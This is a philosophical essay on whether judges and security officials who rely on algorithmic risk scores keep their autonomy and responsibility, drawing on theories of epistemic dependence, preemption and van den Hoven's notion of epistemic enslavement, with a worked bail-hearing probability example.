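# Autonomy and dependence on algorithmic advice in courts and security agencies

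## What it means for an official to decide for herself

Officials in courts, police forces and intelligence agencies now use decision-support systems for many of the decisions that the law assigns to them. This software gives an official a score, an alert, a recommendation, a summary or a draft, and formally leaves the decision to her. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists disagree about how this affects her. On one view, she just has better information. On another, she still formally makes the decision but the software's output determines it, so she loses some of her autonomy, roughly her ability to govern her own judgement and conduct. Most writing on algorithms and autonomy concerns the people being decided about, such as job applicants and prisoners seeking parole, as Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) point out in *Autonomy by Design*, but this section concerns the autonomy of the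 person who decides.

In a hypothetical bail hearing, a judge is considering a twenty-six-year-old man charged with burglary. He has one old conviction for theft, works in a warehouse and lives with his sister. After reading the file, the judge is inclined to release him until trial. Then she sees a risk score labeled "high risk" and orders him held.

That order could have come about in different ways, and it would look the same in each case. Perhaps the score led her to reread the file, where she noticed two missed court dates she had skimmed over, and she now thinks the defendant may well not turn up. She has then weighed the score much as she would weigh a remark from the prosecutor. Or perhaps she found nothing new, but she knows that the tool has predicted missed court dates better than judges have in cases like this one, and she sees no sign that this defendant is unusual. She then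 reasonably trusts a score she cannot check herself, which philosophers call epistemic dependence. Or perhaps she still thinks the file favours release and does not know what the "high risk" label is based on, but signs because the newspapers will report it if she frees a "high risk" man and turns out to be wrong. In that case, the score has settled the matter.

### What makes a decision one's own

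Every decision has causes outside the person who makes it. A judge deciding bail applies a statute she did not write and hears from lawyers who try to persuade her. An account of autonomy therefore has to separate the influences that undermine self-government from those that merely feed into it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* identifies this as the question all such accounts try to answer. Brainwashing and addiction clearly undermine self-government, but a risk score is harder to classify.

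Proceduralists judge whether a person decided for herself by how she reached her decision, regardless of what she decided. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) sets out the conditions they usually impose. The person must be able to reflect, which includes having minimally consistent beliefs. She must in some sense endorse the motives she acts on. And nothing, such as manipulation or coercion, may have subverted her reflection.

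The best-known account of endorsement comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A smoker may want a cigarette but also want not to be moved by that desire. For Frankfurt, a person acts freely when she is moved by a desire that she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by. A judge who follows an algorithm's score, and is glad to be the sort of judge who follows it, would count as acting freely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes two standard objections. The first concerns what it means to "identify" with a desire. If it means only admitting that the desire is mine, an addict can do that. If it means approving of the desire, the requirement is too strict, because many of my traits are authentically mine even though I don't approve of them. The second objection is that manipulation may have produced the higher-order attitude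 itself, so a still higher one is needed to validate it, and so on without end. This objection is a serious one in courts, because an administration that spent ten years telling judges that the software is more objective than they are could produce exactly the gladness that Frankfurt looks for.

Later proceduralists tried to repair the account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explain that Gerald Dworkin dropped the requirement that a person actually identify with her desires and instead required, among other things, that she be able to ask whether she does. John Christman held that an attitude is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. Suppose the bail judge trusts the score mainly because it appears first on her screen and because disagreeing with it takes twenty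 minutes of typing. On Christman's view, her trust is authentically hers unless learning this would dismay her.

Critics of Frankfurt's account of autonomy often cite Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses at length. The wife wears what her husband likes, entertains his friends and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She is entirely content, so Frankfurt's account seems to count her as autonomous. Many readers find that conclusion hard to accept, and would find it just as hard to accept for a judge who happily assumed that any algorithmic score was more reliable than her own judgment.

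Substantive accounts of autonomy require more than procedure. In the strong versions, some preferences, such as a preference for subservience, can never be autonomous, however much a person reflects on them. Weaker versions require certain attitudes towards oneself, such as self-respect. Jovchevski and colleagues draw on the work of Natalie Stoljar and Catriona Mackenzie to apply this idea to people who work with decision-support systems. They argue that the operator must be able to see herself as a legitimate authority on the decisions she makes with the tool. Paul Benson's early work sets out a related requirement, that she know the standards of the particular field, appreciate them and be able to apply them. A judge who can read a score but could not say what the bail statute requires of her would not meet this requirement.

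Marina Oshana treats social circumstances as part of autonomy itself. Rubel, Castro and Pham contrast two of her examples in *Algorithms and Autonomy*. One woman has chosen a life of domestic obedience and loves it, but has no say over money or any other major decision. Another longs for such a life but has the income, education and standing to run her own affairs. Oshana counts only the second woman as autonomous, because only she has the power to govern her life. By the same reasoning, a judge who understands the software perfectly is not governing her own decisions if she will lose her post the third time she releases someone against its advice.

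These richer accounts can make the concept of autonomy lose its neutrality between ways of life. If nobody can autonomously choose to live under another's command, "autonomous" starts to mean "living as the theorist approves". This objection is serious in private life but seems much weaker for a judge, since her office already prescribes what she must attend to and by what standards. Expecting her to regard herself as competent to set bail doesn't interfere with her way of life. One can therefore accept a procedural account of autonomy for how people live and a richer one for how judges decide.

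### Belief, action and the limits of a domain

Autonomy applies to what a person believes as well as to what she does. In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's account of intellectual autonomy, on which an autonomous thinker judges on reasons that she has, whose significance she appreciates, and whose bearing she could explain if asked. For Matheson, the opposite is mere deference, which means believing something solely because someone else says so. Depending on other people does not in itself undermine her autonomy, because they can supply reasons and teach her how to weigh them while leaving the weighing to her.

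By this measure, the judge who went back to the file kept her intellectual autonomy on whether the defendant will appear, while the judge who relied on the tool's track record gave it up. The second judge may still have kept her autonomy on whom to trust about missed court dates, provided she can say why the tool deserves her trust. This leaves open whether she should let the tool's assessment entirely replace her own weighing of the evidence, which philosophers call preemption.

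For Kant, moral autonomy is the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. For an official, it has the more modest meaning of deciding for herself what to do and being able to answer for it with her own reasons. The bail case shows that she can keep moral autonomy while giving up some intellectual autonomy. A judge can rely on an algorithm to forecast whether a defendant will miss his court date and still decide for herself how likely that must be before a court may jail someone it has not convicted. That decision is about liberty, and past data cannot settle it. But whoever decided that "high" risk begins at, say, a 30 per cent chance of a missed date has already made part of that decision, and a judge who reads only the label may never notice.

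A person can also have more autonomy in some parts of her life than in others. Rubel and colleagues describe Ali, an employee who runs most of her life as she pleases, but whose employer keeps assigning her projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for others. She has global autonomy but lacks local autonomy at work. Rubel and colleagues also report Joel Feinberg's distinction between the capacity for self-government and its successful exercise. The frightened bail judge obviously still has the capacity, but it is unclear whether she exercised it when she signed this order.

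Buijsman and colleagues adapt the local idea of autonomy to professional work. They define domain-specific autonomy as the capacity for self-governed action within a realm of skill. It requires competence, the ability to make informed judgements in the field, and authenticity, which means that the values a person brings to the field are really her own. They argue that working with an AI system can shift those values without the person noticing. A judge who sees a risk score in every file, but never a figure for how detention affects a defendant's job or children, might come to weigh risk more heavily without being able to say why. She could still be as independent as ever about her politics, friendships and money.

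People can often rely on tools without losing any autonomy worth keeping. Buijsman and colleagues use the example of a programmer who gradually loses the ability to write code unaided but produces better code with an AI assistant than she used to. This may not be a problem, since people often give up control over a small task and gain it over a larger goal. In a similar example from Matheson, Luna is reading about caffeine and takes its molecular formula from a chemist friend because she would probably get the calculation wrong. A judge who lets software calculate the date on which a sentence ends is in Luna's position, since she was not appointed for her arithmetic.

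### What an office adds

A private person who lets an app choose his dinner, his route to work and his pension fund may be unwise, but those choices are his to give away. A judge has power over a defendant's liberty so that she will judge his case herself, and he has a claim to her judgement and her reasons.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue for such a duty. They begin with the debate over autonomous weapons, in which critics such as Christof Heyns and Robert Sparrow object that a machine cannot appreciate the worth of a human life, so delegating a killing to it disregards the victim's dignity. This objection leads to the demand for a human in the loop. But her presence achieves little if she approves every output. She has to be answerable, which means being able to justify the act by first-order reasons, those that bear on the particular case, such as the fact that a defendant has missed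 two court dates. The fact that the system has usually been right is a second-order reason, a reason for trusting a source. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that where fundamental interests are at stake, a second-order reason alone does not justify following an output in the face of contrary evidence, because the purpose of keeping a person in the loop is to have someone who treats the output as open to challenge.

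A defendant might reasonably prefer an accurate forecast to a conscientious judge. If a tool makes fewer mistakes than judges do, insisting on the judge's own view will keep some people in jail who would otherwise have gone home. Jovchevski and colleagues do not claim that deference is wrong in itself, and they accept that human intervention may even be undesirable where a system reliably outperforms people at something people cannot verify. They object to an operator who has attended to evidence against the output and follows the output anyway, an extreme form of what psychologists call automation bias. A judge's duty to decide for herself therefore allows her to trust the score, as long as she can say something about the particular defendant and would notice if the score were wrong about him.

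The argument about killing seems to apply to bail for the most part, since it is also meant to cover other decisions with grave consequences for the people affected, and weeks in a cell before trial are surely a grave consequence. It would apply much less to a decision about a parking permit.

### Subordination

An official is subordinate to a tool when she formally makes the decisions but its output determines them, because she cannot assess that output or cannot risk departing from it. The first is a failure of competence, which both proceduralists and substantive theorists would recognise. The second is a lack of actual power, which is Oshana's concern. Whether she likes or resents the tool does not determine whether she is subordinate to it.

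One test of whether an official decides for herself is whether good evidence against the output would have changed her decision. Suppose a clerk's note in the bail file shows that the score counted two missed court dates that belong to another man with the same name. The judge who had weighed the score drops the missed dates from her reasoning and releases the defendant. So does the judge who had relied on the tool's track record, because she trusted the tool considerably but not unconditionally, and the note gives her a specific reason to think it is wrong this time. The judge who feared the newspaper reads the note but still keeps him in detention, since the words "high risk" will remain in the file if something happens. A fourth judge, who has never understood how a score depends on the data behind it, also keeps him in detention because she doesn't see that the note undermines the score.

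The phrase "at hand" needs defining, and Jovchevski and colleagues propose a sensible standard for a closely related notion, accessible evidence. Evidence is accessible if someone with the expertise the role requires could, with proper effort, recognise that it contradicts the output. A fact in a database that the judge has no time to open does not count.

The test also explains why how often officials agree with a tool proves little by itself. A judge who follows the score in 95 cases out of 100 may have a good tool and few reasons to doubt it. Whether she decides for herself depends on what she would do in a case where she had such a reason.

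Failing the test is more informative than passing it. Suppose the vendor keeps the algorithm's inputs secret and the court never learns how released defendants went on to behave. A conscientious judge in that court would change her mind on good evidence, so she passes the test as worded, but no such evidence will ever reach her. She is still subordinate to the algorithm, through no fault of her own, because she currently has no means of assessing its output.

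## When deferring to a better judge is rational

The bail judge who relied on the tool's track record detained a man because of a forecast she could not check. Most people rely on others in much the same way for most of their beliefs. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins by listing some of his own beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that nuclear power plants are not safe enough, and that his car keeps stalling because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He has no evidence for any of them. He can imagine collecting the evidence for one, but there is far too much for him to collect it for all of them.

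### Reasons at second hand

Suppose a pathologist testifies that a man died before midnight, and the judge knows no pathology. Only the pathologist has evidence about the time of death, but the judge has good reason to believe that the pathologist has good reason to believe the claim. Hardwig argues that a layperson in the judge's position therefore has good reason herself to believe that the man died before midnight.

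Hardwig admits that the judge's reason for believing the pathologist is an odd kind of reason, because it is evidence that she examined the body and knew how to, not evidence about the time of death. The case for the earlier time is no stronger after the judge hears about her findings than it was before. And if one person relies on another who relies on a third, the chain has to end with somebody who looked at the body. Some philosophers would say that reliable testimony is itself evidence. Hardwig grants in a footnote that the dispute depends on how one understands the word "evidence", and thinks most of his argument still holds as long as the judge's reasons depend on the pathologist's.

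The judge did not examine the body and could not have done so competently. She cannot assess whether the findings support the conclusion, and she might not even understand them. Hardwig holds that her belief is still rational. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each of them would have to take a growing share of its knowledge on trust.

Hardwig argues that deferring to an expert is more rational than thinking for oneself. By "expert" he means someone who has carried out a long and systematic inquiry. Where such inquiry helps to settle a question, an expert's view is less likely to be mistaken than an outsider's. A judge who substitutes her own estimate of the time of death for a pathologist's replaces a better opinion with a worse one. Brief study doesn't change this, and Hardwig thinks a patient should not diagnose himself even after reading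 up a little. The judge can put objections to the pathologist, but only a pathologist can tell whether they are sound, so she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to her.

Hardwig accepts that deferring to an expert undermines a person's intellectual autonomy. He calls the ideal of always thinking for oneself, which he finds in Kant, romantic and unrealistic, because someone who pursued it everywhere would end up with crude and untested beliefs. He allows that a talented person could learn enough to stop depending on any particular expert, and that people choose where to make that effort. Asking one expert about another only adds someone else to depend on.

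A layperson may still refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure from the profession. Such suspicions matter more to an outsider than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument and ignore the motive. A judge who cannot evaluate a risk model can likewise ask who paid for the study that validated it. When experts disagree, Hardwig recommends suspending belief where possible, which is little help to a judge who must rule on a defendant's case.

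His argument also fits software less well at the far end of the chain. The pathologist examined the particular body in question, but nobody in the chain behind a risk score need have examined the defendant. At best, that chain ends with statisticians who compared past scores with what past defendants did, and who therefore have good reason to believe that the tool is right about a certain share of people.

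Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. He argues that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community of researchers as a whole knows it, and he leaves the choice to his readers. Communal knowledge suits physics better than it suits a court, where one named judge signs the order.

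### Choosing whom to trust

If nobody can check everything, perhaps a person can at least decide for herself whom to believe. In *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, Nguyen calls this meta-autonomy. A person with meta-autonomy gathers reasons about which experts to trust and then accepts what they tell her, whereas someone with direct autonomy understands the reasons for her beliefs.

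The philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks that non-experts cannot identify experts, because it takes an expert to recognise one. Nguyen replies that some skills have a litmus test, a kind of success that anyone can see. For example, we can test a self-proclaimed axe-thrower by asking him to hit a target. Few people can assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, so it is reasonable to trust the field and then its own ways of ranking its members. Trust can also pass from one field to another. Nuclear engineering visibly works and relies on theoretical physics, which gives an outsider some reason to trust the physicists.

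Missed court dates are easy to count, but a court can use them to check a bail tool's predictions only for the defendants it releases. Defendants it detains never get the chance to turn up on their own, so the court cannot tell which of the tool's predictions about them were wrong.

Nguyen defends meta-autonomy mainly by comparing it with intellectual servility, the habit of accepting any claim to authority at face value. Someone who has reasons for her trust can withdraw it when a field starts to fail. But she will be slow to do so because she is far from the evidence, and Nguyen concedes that such distant control may seem deeply unsatisfying. The more layers separate a person from the reasons for her belief, the less easily she can adapt when circumstances change.

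His more serious worry is about defeaters, facts that would show that a conclusion fails in a particular case. A physical therapist, for example, recommends an exercise for stiff shoulders. It works, and the patient teaches it to his friends, not knowing that it is useless for stiffness after a car accident and harmful for people with a certain trapped nerve. He chose the right expert and still misapplies her correct advice. Choosing well whom to trust does not solve this problem, because the person applying the advice is not the expert. Similarly, a judge can have excellent grounds for trusting a risk tool in general and still not know that it performs badly for, say, defendants who have just moved from another state.

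Explaining a risk tool's inner workings to a judge might make things worse. Nguyen argues that transparency can give outsiders an illusion of control, because they see an argument that looks good but miss the conditions under which it fails. He prefers sealed modules, like a laboratory blood test that comes with strict instructions for taking the sample and a long list of what might have gone wrong with the result. By that standard, a judge doesn't need the source code, but along with a "high risk" label she needs to know which defendants the tool covers and what commonly makes a score unreliable.

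Nguyen also describes a more confident sort of trust, which he calls delegational autonomy. He once wrote a paper with an expert on game design because neither of them had time to master the other's literature. Each relied on work he could not fully assess, and both signed the result. Nguyen argues that a person who delegates like this remains autonomous because she actively chooses to trust and treats herself as responsible for the whole. The law expects something similar of a judge, although a judge cannot question an algorithm the way Nguyen could question his co-author.

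### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

A judge who has good reason to trust a tool must still decide whether to treat its score as one more piece of evidence or let it replace her own weighing of the file. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directive replaces the reasons it rests on. An arbitrator has already weighed both parties' arguments, so a party who weighs them again alongside the ruling counts the same reasons twice.

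Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief. *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities* (Croce, 2018) summarises her view that a layperson can rationally believe on authority when she conscientiously judges the authority more likely than she is to form true beliefs and avoid false ones in some domain.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the same position to software and calls it AI preemptionism. On this view, when a system is a recognised authority in some domain, its output should replace the user's own reasons for and against a claim. The main argument is that if a source has a track record of reliably outperforming you, any compromise between its verdicts and your own risks lowering accuracy towards your level. Lange adds that software does not get tired or face the social and economic pressures that human experts do. But the company that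 sells the software has a commercial interest in it, so Hardwig's question about who has a stake in the answer applies to the company.

### A tool that is right more often

A small calculation shows how strong the track-record argument is. Suppose a tool correctly forecasts whether a defendant will appear in 80 per cent of cases, and the judge, working from the file alone, in 70 per cent. Suppose also that half of all defendants would appear, that tool and judge are each as accurate about those who would appear as about those who wouldn't, and that their errors are independent. In 100 cases, the results will on average look like this:

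| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 56 | 24 |
| Tool wrong | 14 | 6 |

Suppose a judge and an algorithmic tool assess the same 100 cases, and the judge is right in 70 and the tool in 80. They disagree in 38 cases, and the tool is right in 24 of those, or about 63 per cent. A judge who only wants to be right as often as possible should therefore follow the tool every time, which makes her right in 80 cases. If she followed her own view in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she would be right in 75 on average. Under the best policy her own view never changes the outcome, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that a judge will correct the tool's mistakes.

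The tool is right in most disagreements even if its errors and the judge's are not independent. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both rely on the same criminal record, the tool is right in more than 63 per cent of disagreements. Even if the judge were right in every case that the tool got wrong, the tool would still be right in 60 per cent of disagreements.

The assumption of even odds matters much more. If only one defendant in five would miss his date and the other numbers stayed the same, a tool's prediction of a missed date would be right 70 per cent of the time when the judge agreed, but only 0.048/(0.048 + 0.112), or 30 per cent, when she expected him to appear. So whenever the tool predicts a missed date, the best forecast is the judge's. Predicting a missed date only when both the tool and the judge do would be right in about 86 per cent of cases, compared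 with 80 per cent for the tool alone.

A judge may also care about more than being right as often as possible. In the even-odds case, she might think a court should not jail an unconvicted man unless he is at least 75 per cent likely to miss his court date. Based on the tool's forecast alone, the probability is 80 per cent, which is enough to detain him. If she disagrees with the forecast, the probability drops to 63 per cent and she should release him. Her disagreement changes what she should do even though it doesn't change which forecast is more likely to be right, and preemption would have her ignore it.

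So far, the judge has had no special knowledge of the man in front of her. Now suppose the clerk's note shows her that the score counted another man's missed dates. Before the note, the odds that the tool was right in a disagreement were 24 to 14, or 12 to 7. A new fact makes the tool more likely to be wrong than right if that fact is more than 12/7 times, or about 1.7 times, as likely to come up when the tool is wrong as when it is right. If the note is five times as likely to come up when the tool is wrong, the chance that the tool is right falls to 12/(12 + 35), about 26 per cent, and she should go with her own view.

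The fact has to be new, because if she had already relied on it in forming her opinion, she would be counting it twice. She also has to be able to tell such cases from ordinary ones, which takes case-specific knowledge of when the tool goes wrong. A judge who finds something special about every defendant will still be right 70 per cent of the time.

### Lange's alternative

Critics of preemption also begin with evidence that the tool lacks. Authorities are fallible, and a layperson sometimes has a reason the authority never considered. Lange thinks software makes this problem worse. Because a system is opaque and usually right, its users may assume it has already taken their reasons into account, and so defer to it less critically than they would to a person. He argues for this conclusion but does not test it with experiments on users.

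Another objection is that preemption can trap people who have learned to trust a bad authority. Human experts sometimes reveal that they are unreliable by hesitating or contradicting themselves, but Lange argues that software lacks such clear signs of failure. If every judge in a courthouse replaced her own view with the score, nobody there would have an independent opinion that could help them notice when the scores were wrong.

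Critics also complain that preemption, in which a person defers to an adviser instead of weighing her own reasons, cuts her off from her grounds for belief. Someone who adopts a doctor's opinion can usually reconstruct some of the doctor's reasoning. An opaque system gives only a verdict, so a judge who sets her own reasons aside has no others to replace them. A defender of preemption could fairly reply that the judge can remember her reasons without counting them toward her decision. But if her reading of the file never affects the decision, she will probably read it less carefully every year.

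Lange proposes instead that outputs should be contributory reasons, which a user adds to her own. In practice, she defers by default but withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

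He claims that this keeps experts in practice, because they must watch for the exceptions, and that it justifies human oversight on grounds of accuracy alone. It also makes some distrust of AI rational. Lange expects that few current systems will easily meet the standard for deference, which includes sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to detect errors.

His rule is closer to preemption than the phrase "contributory reasons" suggests, because when none of the four situations arises, the user defers and her own opinion again has no effect. The calculation supports this rule for a judge who only wants accurate forecasts at even odds, but not for one with a 75 per cent threshold, whose ordinary disagreement ought to count even when she has no new evidence. It would count if he consistently treated outputs as contributory reasons.

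### Whether software can be an authority

Lange's rule applies to artificial epistemic authorities, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any. Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems may qualify. On the functional account that Lange attributes to him, an authority must be better placed to provide reliable knowledge, but it doesn't need beliefs or an intention to communicate. Lange agrees, and points out that some systems already give reliable advice that their users cannot match. He thinks the intuition that software already works as an authority is a reason to reject theories that require authorities to have beliefs. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, criticises Hauswald and others for revising existing concepts to suit AI, which he thinks does little to answer the important questions.

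Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems have any expertise. On their view, expertise requires a relation to understanding that these systems lack and intellectual abilities that they do not display. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't oblige anyone to rely on them. The University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, in *New Publication*, summarises the paper as allowing AI only weak authority in certain contexts. Ferrario and his co-authors do think that a person who successfully makes a system her own can form a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority.

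The case for deferring to a better judge depends only on the judge's accuracy, so it holds even if an algorithm doesn't understand what it is judging. A sensible doctor trusts a thermometer over the palm of her hand, though nobody thinks the thermometer understands fever. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend the comparison between AI and experts on related grounds. They say it was never meant to prove that AI is an expert, only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust.

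But understanding matters for work that a thermometer doesn't do, such as recognising an unusual case or explaining why it is unusual. In bail hearings, that work falls to the judge. The judge and the tool might together form a hybrid expert if the judge knows what the score covers and checks its inputs, but not if the judge reads only the label.

Accountability raises a separate difficulty. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) replies to Hauswald that if large language models cannot take responsibility for what they produce, they cannot be epistemic authorities. This seems too strong as a claim about belief, because an anonymous almanac can be right about the tides. It is more plausible as a claim about official roles. If the tool cannot answer for a wrongful detention, the judge must, and she will need to be able to explain her decision.

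### Dividing the work of deliberation

People often follow guidance they cannot explain, even without software. In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira describes this as a division of deliberative labour, in which some people do the reasoning and others act on the result. He distinguishes knowing conformity, in which a person understands why the guidance is right, from mere conformity, in which she only knows how to follow it. A child who avoids the stove because her parents told her to is merely conforming, but she avoids a burn as surely as a child who understands heat. Similarly, a bank manager can approve the right loans by following an algorithm that nobody at the bank can explain.

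Ferreira regards mere conformity as second best but still good. People who refused it could achieve only what they could work out for themselves, and would gain no understanding by refusing. So he concludes that following an inscrutable process does not undermine a person's agency and may extend it.

He assumes that the process works and that its aim is worthwhile. He thinks an inscrutable process can be judged only by its outcomes. This is hard for courts, which cannot observe what detained defendants would have done if released. He also admits that people who merely conform are bad at extending guidance to new cases. The manager may notice that the algorithm uses customer reviews, but he can do little with that without knowing how much weight they carry. Software can also learn the wrong pattern. Some programs for diagnosing skin cancer learned to associate it with rulers, because doctors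 more often place rulers next to lesions that turn out to be cancerous.

Courts already divide the work of deliberation to some extent. Ferreira cites the legal scholar Yoav Dotan on "avoidance deference", in which one court accepts another's conclusion without engaging with its reasoning, sometimes because it doubts its own expertise. Deferring to an algorithm is similar, but only up to a point, because, as Ferreira acknowledges, we can at least in principle ask other people for their reasons, which we can't do with the most complex algorithms.

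He also concedes that conformity is not enough where the purpose of a practice is that its participants understand what they are doing. Education is his clearest example, and he notes that others have seriously argued the same about legal judgments. If a bail hearing exists only to predict which defendants will return to court, a judge may follow a good tool much as the child follows her parents. If it also exists so that somebody who understands the case decides whether the defendant goes to jail, she can get the prediction right and still not have done her job. Jeroen van den Hoven goes further, arguing that people who depend on an expert system can lose their autonomy to it, which he calls epistemic enslavement.

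## Van den Hoven's argument that users can lose their autonomy to an expert system

Van den Hoven, a philosopher of technology at Delft, made this argument in a chapter on moral responsibility and public office for van de Donk and Snellen's handbook, *Public Administration in an Information Age* (1998). Rooksby (2009) summarises and criticises the chapter in *How to be a responsible slave*. The reconstruction below relies on this critic's summary, though she quotes van den Hoven on the main points.

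The chapter is about expert information systems, which Rooksby defines as computers that store, generate and retrieve information for people making decisions. The more complex ones also recommend actions. By this definition, both a police database of stolen cars and the software that produces a bail court's risk scores are expert information systems.

In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, van den Hoven accepts that expert systems help people reason and decide, which he calls "epistemic empowerment". But he worries that this help may take users to a point where "their cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp". Such a user can act on conclusions she could never have reached alone, but can no longer work out for herself what is right or account to others for what she did. He contrasts this with Kant's ideal that everyone should think for himself.

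### The epistemic niche

Van den Hoven calls the workplace that produces this problem an epistemic niche. In Rooksby's summary, a workplace is a niche if it meets four conditions:

1. Nobody can monitor everything the computers are doing, because some of it is inaccessible or because there is too much of it to follow.
2. The user has very little time, has to decide anyway, and cannot get expert help from outside.
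3. The system may contain errors. Its model of the world may be wrong, it may break down on slightly unusual cases, it may have bugs that testing missed, and connecting it to other systems may have effects that nobody predicted.
4. As a result, people cannot use discussion to find out whether the system is reliable, as they would with a human expert.

A lawyer who doubts a pathologist can ask her how she reached her conclusion, put a rival's opinion to her and see how she responds. In a niche, nobody can question the software this way, and there would be no time to do so even if they could. Rooksby points out that the fourth condition follows from the other three.

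Whether an official works in a niche depends on her circumstances as well as on the software. A judge with forty bail hearings in a day must rule on each within a few minutes and cannot consult a statistician. If the vendor also keeps the risk model secret, she is in a niche. A judge who has three weeks before a sentencing might see a score from the same model, but she can ask for a report on it or hear a defence expert. She may still be unable to check the score herself, but she isn't under the pressure that van den Hoven describes.

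### From the niche to lost responsibility

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A user has good reason to accept a system's output but cannot check it herself, so she is epistemically dependent on the system.
2. She is also "narrowly embedded" in an epistemic niche that contains the system. Anyone in this position who is epistemically dependent on the system is epistemically enslaved to it.
3. She does not know the grounds for the claims she accepts, so she lacks intellectual autonomy.
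4. Because she lacks intellectual autonomy, she cannot decide for herself what to do, and she cannot fully justify her actions to others.
5. Deciding for oneself and accounting for one's actions are part of what moral autonomy is, so she lacks moral autonomy too.
6. She is therefore not morally responsible for a disaster that results from her use of the system, even if her own action caused it.

The third step seems to need only epistemic dependence. Hardwig doesn't know the grounds for his belief that smoking causes cancer either, and he doesn't work in a niche. But he could investigate if he had to, and delay acting on the belief until he had. A user in a niche can do neither at the moment of decision.

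Van den Hoven also argues that people cannot simply choose what to believe. A person cannot, for example, make herself believe that it is raining when she sees that it is dry. Someone who works in a niche has been trained to regard the system's picture of the world as accurate, so Van den Hoven concludes that she has no choice but to believe its output.

The fourth step is open to doubt even without Rooksby's objections. A bail judge who relies on a forecast can still set the level of risk that justifies detention, so van den Hoven needs a reason to think that losing her independence on one question of fact also means losing it on what she ought to do about that fact. His claim that she cannot *fully* justify her decision is stronger, because the score's track record gives her only a second-order reason.

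### Ordinary dependence

Rooksby objects that epistemic enslavement is too common to remove responsibility. She lacks the skill to cross-examine her mechanic usefully, and she probably won't find any mistake he has made. Depending on a human expert therefore has every defining feature of a niche except the pressure to decide quickly, and people often face that too. By van den Hoven's definition, she says, she is enslaved to her mechanic, to the makers of her power tools and even to her glasses. If enslavement removed responsibility, people would be responsible for much less than we normally think.

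Her examples are weaker than they look. Glasses with the wrong lenses blur everything, so the wearer notices the error and can take them off. A driver who doubts her mechanic can usually take the car to another garage, but a user in a niche has nobody else to ask.

Sometimes a driver can do none of this. Suppose her brakes fail on a motorway the day after a mechanic serviced them, and she hits another car. She does seem to have an excuse, and van den Hoven could say that it holds however often people need it. But nobody would explain her innocence by saying that she had lost her moral autonomy. She reasonably believed that the brakes worked. If reasonable ignorance excuses the driver, it should also excuse the user of an expert system, and the idea of enslavement adds nothing to the excuse.

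Van den Hoven could reply that a mechanic is a person. Rooksby reports van den Hoven's worry that when the "expert" is a machine, responsibility may disappear, since the machine cannot bear any. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a similar problem among researchers. Philosophers of science largely agree that scientists must trust colleagues whose work they use but cannot check, and that trust is possible only between people who can be held accountable. Scientists cannot fully check AI applications either, but AI applications cannot be held accountable, so this account does not cover them.

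Rooksby answers that people have always relied on equipment, and that when it breaks, its designer or builder may not be at fault. This is reasonable for a snapped cable but less convincing for a risk score, because somebody chose the data and decided where "high risk" begins. Still, her answer is good enough against van den Hoven's conclusion, because users may still be responsible for their own actions even if nobody on the software's side is responsible for an error.

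### Accepting without believing

Rooksby agrees that people cannot believe whatever they like, but she denies that an expert system compels belief. She usually believes the petrol gauge in her car, with good reason, yet nothing forces her to. In her main example, an air traffic controller sees a plane heading for a runway that the computer display shows as clear. The controller has no time to consult anyone, and may well go on believing her own eyes over the display.

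She may also act as if the runway were clear. Rooksby explains this with the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing something, which is feeling that it is true, and accepting it, which is deciding to use it as a premise in reasoning whether or not one feels it is true. The controller believes that the runway is blocked but accepts that it is clear, because the system is usually much more reliable than she is. Similarly, a market analyst can doubt a program's recommendation and still carry it out, on the grounds that the program has more expertise than he does.

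Van den Hoven could fairly answer that this does little for the controller's autonomy, because the opinion she has kept makes no difference to what happens. Rooksby concedes that people in niches may have no reasonable alternative to accepting an output. She insists only that after a disaster they should defend themselves by arguing that deferring was rational, not that they had no choice.

The difference between these defences matters for autonomy because someone who pleads compulsion doesn't have to give reasons, while someone who says that deferring was rational does. She has to explain why she thought the system more reliable than herself on that kind of question, and whether anything that day should have made her doubt it. A controller has kept what Nguyen calls meta-autonomy if she can explain this, but not if she can only say that her supervisor told her to follow the display.

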